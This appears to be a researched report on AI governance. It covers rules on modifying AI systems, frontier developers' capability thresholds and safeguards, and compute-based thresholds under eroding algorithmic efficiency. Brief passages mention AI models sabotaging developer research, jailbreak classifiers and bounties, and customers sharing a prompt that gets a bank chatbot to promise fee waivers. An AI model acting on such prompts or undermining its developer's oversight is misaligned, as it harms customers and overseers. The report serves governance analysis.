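The EU's rule on substantial modification doesn't apply to the chatbot because it isn't high-risk. American regulators' main guidance on models doesn't apply either. When they updated it in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because, as the OCC put it, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance does cover a conventional credit-scoring model. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should validate such a model even when it comes from a vendor, monitor it and document any customisation. So the bank has fuller guidance for a credit model that may change once a year than for a chatbot whose model may change every few months. Neither document is a strict rulebook, though. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, the April guidance includes a disclaimer that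 departing from it may not in itself lead to criticism from supervisors.

The bank can't make its vendor responsible for the whole problem. In September 2026, four federal agencies proposed new guidance on third parties to replace their 2023 guidance, which remains in effect until the new version is final. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

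The answer would be different in the EU. From December 2027, a vendor that replaced the model inside the bank's credit-scoring tool would have to decide whether the change was substantial, which depends largely on whether its original assessment anticipated such a replacement. The bank, as deployer, would still have to monitor the tool and suspend it if necessary. Article 27 would also require the bank to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and to update that assessment if it considered the information out of date.

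### Changes in the system and changes around it

A system changes when it gets new weights (the parameters a model learns in training), tools or permissions. But its risk can also change when different people use it or when people use it in new ways. Rules about modifications work much better for changes to the system than for changes in who uses it or how.

| Change | In the system or around it? | Would a rule about changes apply? | Would monitoring catch it? |
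|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor installs new weights | In | ISO and OCC: if significant or material. EU: if the system is high-risk and the change meets the legal test | Yes, if measured performance changes |
| Chatbot gains permission to move money | In | ISO and OCC: almost certainly. EU: only if the system is or becomes high-risk | Yes, through transaction records |
| Vendor loosens a safety filter | In | As for new weights | Only if someone tests requests the filter used to block |
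| Bank opens the chatbot to teenagers | Around | ISO and OCC: probably. EU: only if this changes the purpose in a way the Act covers | Yes, if the bank separates results by age |
| Another vendor updates a connected system | Around | Often not | Possibly; Article 72 covers interactions where relevant |
| Each answer uses more inference compute | In if the vendor changes the default; around if users choose it | Unclear | Only if tests include the new setting |
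| Users learn better prompts | Around | No | Only if staff look for new kinds of use |

A periodic review could cover every row, but it might come months late. It also needs an earlier assessment for comparison, which many general-purpose systems lack. In another of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a general AI assistant. HR staff first use it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates systematically. Nobody has modified the assistant or decided to deploy a recruitment tool, and there is no original conformity assessment of a "recruitment assistant" to compare the new use with. The problem is harder if the assistant can plan and use tools, because it may start doing high-risk work that no employee specifically assigned to it.

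Inference compute doesn't fit clearly into either group. If the vendor makes the model reason for ten times as long by default, an organisation could reasonably call that a significant change under ISO/IEC 42001. If a customer pays for the longer setting, the answers may be much better even though the weights, tools and permissions haven't changed. The main reassessment rules in NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's high-risk chapter don't mention inference compute. ISO's standard has a control for documenting computing resources, but a bank that rents a model may never see the compute figures.

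Better prompting leaves even less of a record. Suppose customers discover a phrasing that gets the chatbot to promise fee waivers, and share it online. Neither the vendor nor the bank has changed anything. The chatbot would still pass the old test, because nobody used that phrasing when the bank collected its 5,000 questions. To find the problem, staff would have to read recent transcripts or add new prompts to the test.

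## How do frontier developers tie safeguards to capability?

Most rules for reassessing a system depend on someone noticing that it has changed. Companies that train frontier models have also written policies based on a model's capabilities, regardless of how it gained them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one by 2025.

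### Thresholds instead of probabilities

Developers have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic, so frontier safety policies tie safeguards to what a model can do. The developer names a dangerous ability and sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model has enough of that ability to need stronger protection. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, or can't rule that out, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further.

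"Going further" may mean releasing the model, using it inside the company or continuing to train it. A model that could help a terrorist does little harm as long as only trusted staff can use it and nobody steals its weights, but one that could sabotage its developer's research is dangerous as soon as staff give it access to their computers.

The developer has to test early, because good safeguards can take months to build. It also has to try hard to get the model to succeed, because a test that leaves out techniques an attacker would use can make the model look safer than it is. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ones, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or picking the best of several answers, but it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

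### Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that can only repeat a textbook or help with a poison for a single victim therefore stays below the threshold.

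Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has required staff to make the case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It doesn't name a test or a pass mark. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one.

Suppose the company gives 40 science graduates a harmless task that resembles making a weapon. Half use a search engine and complete an average of 5 of the 20 key steps. The other half use the model and average 11. The six extra steps might not be significant help if nobody in either group got past the hardest step, without which there is no weapon. The staff have to weigh this with everything else they know. That is probably better than relying on one score, but it makes it easier for a company that is keen to release a model to interpret the results as reassuring.

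In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. It calls them ASL-3 protections, after its AI Safety Levels, and promises in the current policy to maintain or improve them. They include:

- classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block dangerous ones
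- controls on which trusted users can get an exemption
- attacks by Anthropic's own testers, and payments to outsiders who find a way past the classifiers
- security measures against theft of the model's weights

The higher threshold is for new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, for a wider range of uses. It recommends more for the industry, probably including security at about level 4 of the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so a model could reach the higher threshold without the security Anthropic thinks it needs.

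Safeguards can also fail after a developer has correctly decided that it needs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the model again wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem was in whether the classifiers were running.

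Anthropic itself disclosed the failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

### What triggers a new assessment?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reassess when capability rises, but they describe the trigger differently. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical.

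| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks; automated AI research and misalignment |
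| What triggers an assessment | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover | A new frontier model, or a version with meaningful new capabilities |
| Regular schedule | A Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |

Anthropic is the only one of the three with a regular schedule. Its Risk Reports cover every model it has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company. The Next Web notes that the August report covered a model Anthropic had no plans to release.

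Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If staff start using a model on 1 February and the company makes this determination on 10 March, the analysis is due by 9 April, more than two months after staff began using the model. If the company didn't make the determination until May, the analysis would be due correspondingly later.

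OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit about changes to a model and its use. Besides new models, it covers significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it. It also covers small updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Covering distilled models is a useful addition to a rule based on training compute, because they may take little compute to train.

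Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the latest of four versions since May 2024. On its frontier safety page, the company commits to detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, it would assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions of that model if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

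All three depend on words like "significantly", "plausibly" and "meaningful", and each company decides what they mean. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, finds OpenAI's structure more sensible than before but objects that its safeguards sections generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

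### What happened to the compute multiples?

The early policies had numerical triggers. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It also required tests every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model without another large training run.

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's first policy. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, used a twofold increase in effective compute.

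Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Its next model uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and methods that are 2.5 times as efficient:

increase in effective compute = 2 × 2.5 = 5

OpenAI's and Anthropic's old rules would have required a test, and Google DeepMind's wouldn't. But the gain of 2.5 is only an estimate. If the true gain could be from 1.5 to 3.5, effective compute has grown between threefold and sevenfold, and the developer can't be sure that even Anthropic's rule applies.

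Anthropic's original policy also had a safety buffer. The warning level in its tests was supposed to be low enough that a model just below it would still be short of the real threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which left some margin for error. But to set the warning level, the testers had to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do.

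Frontier developers couldn't tie safeguards to capability with confidence. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that in one area of testing it had not explicitly tried to establish the safety buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also finished its latest round of tests three days late, though it said the delay had allowed for better tests. The company concluded that these issues posed at most minimal risk to the safety of its models.

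Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. The fourfold trigger remained until February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced it with Risk Reports. The trigger now appears only in the policy's changelog, where Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite but gives no separate reason for dropping the trigger.

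The other two multiples are also gone. In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced its multiple with early-warning tests that the company could run more often if models improved faster. OpenAI had dropped its multiple by April 2025.

The replacements can cover improvements that never show up in training compute, such as better tools. But an auditor with access to the training records could have checked, at least roughly, whether a developer had passed a fourfold increase. It is harder to show that a developer wrongly decided that its new model wasn't "significantly" more capable.

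### Does the developer have to stop?

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 rewrite ended that general promise. Anthropic now argues that the risk to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

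Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk before it continues. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that same argument. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safeguards.

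Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but doesn't commit to pausing. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

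OpenAI also loosened its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and that safety experts disagreed about the new rules. The new rules also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

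Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since one company's pause might achieve little, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. A threshold is then mostly a commitment to do more safety work and explain the results. Anthropic says the best solution would probably be for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

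### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly does this. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it is meeting its legal duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

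A signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office access to it. The framework must set measurable risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached. The signatory must also explain which safeguards each tier requires and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Developers then forecast when their models will reach the next tier. Suppose a developer has three tiers for cyberattacks, and its best model is in the second. A model in the third could break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer estimates that it will have such a model between March and September 2027. If the safeguards for the third tier take nine months to build, and the developer hasn't started on them by December 2026, it is already late.

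Signatories must also set trigger points for lighter tests throughout the model's life. They can base these on time, stage of development, training compute, inference compute, who has access to the model or which tools it can use. The developer in the example might run automated tests every four weeks, after each doubling of training compute, and whenever it lets the model reason for much longer. Including inference compute is an advance on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, though the developer chooses which triggers to use.

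Before releasing the model, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the risks, the test results and the safeguards. It must update the report if it has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds, for example because new tools or more inference compute have made the model much more capable. It must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months.

The developer still proposes its own tiers and level of acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to an office that can ask for more information. The Commission can fine the developer for breaking the underlying law.

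In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI sets its own rules, remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

### The White House accord

The United States has taken a looser approach. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are both internal and external, and that the White House was considering whether to make the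 accord binding.

On 3 December, the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which is "nonbinding" according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Board reviews are also scheduled for January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

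The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. That may not matter much if they spend January learning how each company works. How useful the auditors are will depend more on what they can see, whether they can publish it, and what happens if they find a problem.

### How the policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compares the policies of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and suggestions for improvement.

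Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate, specified a capability threshold at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

These scores measure only written policies, so a developer would score well even if it ignored a well-written policy, and good unwritten habits would not count. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and someone who doubts that nuclear power is a good model for AI might weight them differently. Several of the policies have also changed since they were scored. Anthropic's Risk Reports might earn it some points, but the rewrite that introduced them also weakened its promise to pause, which was one of the study's criteria.

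### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

AI that speeds up AI research has been the most revealing test of a policy so far. If models help build better models, every other dangerous ability could arrive sooner, and developers would have less time to prepare.

Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second case has two main conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

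Effective compute survives here as a way to explain what doubling means. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year:

normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9-fold
normal progress in two years = 9 × 9 = 81-fold

At double the rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, so the usual 9-fold yearly increase would become 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough to double the rate, because they would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

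Anthropic has struggled to apply this threshold. In February 2026, under an earlier definition, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argues that the threshold should identify the start of rapid self-improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect.

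### The August report and METR's review

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on this risk twice. In May 2026, it found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion and had overlooked acceleration short of full automation (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public version.

The next report, in August, covered the period to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's main codebases. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace.

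Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

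METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) concludes that the August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's public sentence wasn't clearly false. But it left out an important doubt, because the policy attaches consequences to a threshold of 2. An employee with access to the private report could see that the company might have crossed the threshold, while an outside reader would probably have concluded that it hadn't.

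In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk that the policy addresses. But because of the redactions, readers can't verify the estimate themselves and have to trust METR, which relied on the records and interviews Anthropic gave it.

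Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press story cited by Brinsa. He said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other companies how to go faster.

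Anthropic said in a securities filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

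Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree that the company has crossed the threshold but disagree about whether progress has already doubled. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts the same as an observed one. This is sensible for an early warning, because waiting for several generations of models to confirm the trend would use up the time the warning is meant to provide. But by the same reasoning, Anthropic could have declared the threshold crossed in August if it already expected progress to double.

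Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to delay development only if one of its two promises about competitors applies. Its models now count as "highly capable", so if any Risk Report covers one and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must read a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. Anthropic has also said it will attempt ambitious security projects, test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, and log all critical activity in its AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats.

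## How fast does the link between compute and capability change?

A rule written in FLOP stays accurate only while each FLOP yields about the same amount of capability. That amount has risen for more than a decade as researchers have found better ways to train models, but estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to about 50-fold. At those rates, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in anywhere from seven months to more than four years. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each task, or transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one.

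### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and seeing how much less training compute later models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to predict text equally well fell. It halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

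In December 2025, Ho and colleagues arrived at about sixfold, using their equation capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. They first estimated k, the return on extra compute, from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained the four models in each family with the same methods and data, so differences within a family should mostly come from compute. With k set to the average of the three families, they could calculate b, the quality of the methods, for other models. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year:

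yearly gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small change in k changes the gain a lot. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20, which gives a gain of about fourfold, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also looked at the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not these were the most capable. This group can include a small model with excellent methods. The gain for this group was about ninefold.

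| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Accuracy in recognising images | 1.7-fold | Not calculated here |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Accuracy in predicting text | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Combined score on many tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | Combined score on many tests | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

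The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can raise a model's test scores without making it better at predicting text, so the 2025 estimate includes gains that the 2024 one leaves out. Some of the sixfold gain may come from inference compute. The equation contains only training compute, so when a model scores higher because it reasons for longer, the improvement ends up in b as if it came from better training methods.

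Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examined an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Small experiments and published results on individual innovations could explain less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the gap came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older networks grows with scale. A university group training small models may therefore have gained far less than a frontier developer. Ho and colleagues, who made the earlier estimate, assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test alternatives.

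The sixfold figure is probably the most relevant to laws about frontier models, since it measures what the most capable models can do. But it depends on three model families from one company, and a gain of threefold a year would also fit the evidence.

### How long a threshold lasts

If methods become g times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is:

compute needed later = compute needed now / g^t

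Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP today to train a model that can find and exploit flaws in a well-defended network. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the same ability would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

| Gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
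| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from September 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 1.2 × 10^25 now, close to the EU's threshold. If it falls threefold a year, the same capability would need about 2.7 × 10^25. In both cases, a developer could now build a model with that capability using well under California's threshold.

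This arithmetic assumes that the developer has the latest methods. Companies keep many of them secret, so a newcomer may need several times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. A discovery could also cut the requirement suddenly, and a regulator could not predict that from the yearly average.

Developers have also been buying more chips. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database from the research group Epoch AI. If methods also improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows about 26-fold a year. Even if methods stopped improving, at that rate of compute growth the largest training run in 19 months would be ten times the size of a threshold set at today's largest run.

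### More computation per task

A trained model can often solve harder problems when it has more inference compute. The simplest way to use it is to try again. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software, and its attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.95^n

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and 99.4% after 100. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a given problem. The user must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy for an attack on software, since it either works or doesn't, and much harder for a business plan.

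Longer reasoning lets a model write out intermediate steps, check them and go back when it finds a mistake, so it can handle problems too long to solve in one go. As Tillman argued, some recent models keep improving when they reason for much longer than they did in training.

None of this needs much computation compared with training. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so for the model with 200 billion parameters that needed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, one answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much but about one three-millionth of the training compute. On H100 chips at 40% of peak speed and an assumed $2 an hour, the hundred attempts would cost about $6. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than that, which would raise the cost.

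In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences of scaling inference depend greatly on whether developers use the extra inference during training or at deployment, when customers use the model.

If developers use extra inference compute at deployment, capability depends on how much a user spends, so one customer can get much better work than another out of the same model. Ord thinks that rapid growth in inference at deployment would derail governance based on training-compute thresholds. Given a large enough budget, a model below a threshold could outperform one above it, so a regulator would also have to know how people ran the model. But the first model to match human experts might be too expensive to run in large numbers, which would limit its immediate impact, and stolen weights would be worth less to a thief without many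 chips.

Inference during training has lasting effects. A developer lets a model think for a long time about a problem, keeps the best answers and trains the model to produce similar answers quickly. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model on harder problems. Ord considers the effects less certain here. The gains could resemble those from larger pretraining runs, or each round could help the next enough for the model to improve itself very quickly.

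A rule based on training compute can cover some of this second kind of inference. The EU's guidelines count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data, including answers the developer discards. But a FLOP spent on generating and selecting answers may not add as much capability as a FLOP of pretraining, so two models with equal totals can differ considerably in capability. The improvement also happens inside the company before release, so a rule that starts with a public release would come too late.

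### Distillation

Through distillation, a small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, which has already done the compute-intensive search for good answers. Those answers are usually cleaner than ordinary internet text, so the small model learns more from each example.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation of efficiency gains because some of the compute behind a distilled model's ability was used to train its parent model. Counting only the distilled model's own training run can make it look far more efficient than it is. The sixfold figure therefore doesn't measure how quickly a follower can catch up by copying. Once one company has trained a model with a dangerous ability and sells access to it, others may be able to approach that ability for much less than the first company spent, even without any new training method. They would still need to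 get enough answers from the parent model, which its developer can try to prevent.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute went into the latest Claude models. Kaplan then put a set of models below 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. "In many cases they used considerably less," he wrote, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A colleague clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, which matters for comparing them with California's law because the law counts it too.

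Public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, had estimated 3 × 10^26 for the original training of the Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make his earlier estimate at least three times too high for those models. Possible reasons include the number format the chips used and the size of the models, neither of which Anthropic publishes.

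Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, and published data on some older models show how much of that progress can come after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss. On AECI, Anthropic's index of capability across many tests, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions varied. Still, loss alone can't easily explain why GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite its better loss.

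In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. At $2 an hour, that is $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Most of the money must therefore go to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments that make the next training run more efficient. A compute threshold for a single training run measures very little of this spending.

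### A model below the threshold, a company above it

California's law can apply to a company but not to most of its models. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has one model above 10^26 FLOP, but it has to report on new models only if they are also above that threshold.

Suppose company A releases six models in a year, one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the other five with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each. Company B has better methods and has never used more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. Both earn over $500 million, so either would have to publish a safety framework if it were a frontier developer.

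| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer in California? | Yes | No |
| Must publish a safety framework there? | Yes | No |
| Must publish information there on each new frontier model? | For one model | For none |
| Presumption of systemic risk in the EU? | All six models | Every model above 10^25 |

Company A's situation may resemble Anthropic's. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model would be enough to bring the company under the law. The law would still not require model reports for Anthropic's other models, even if one of them was among the most capable in the world when it came out.

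Company B shows a bigger gap in coverage. If its methods are six times as efficient as those of a year earlier, its largest run used 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the older methods. Its model should match one trained a year earlier with more than five times the threshold, yet neither the model nor the company is covered. New York's law has the same threshold, so it wouldn't cover company B either. A company has to be unusually efficient to fall into this gap today, but if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, such companies would soon be ordinary.

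Nesov's guesses about Anthropic suggest how quickly the link between compute and capability could change. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer with those methods could now match it with about 10^26 FLOP. Both inputs are estimates by Nesov, a commenter whose previous estimates were too high.

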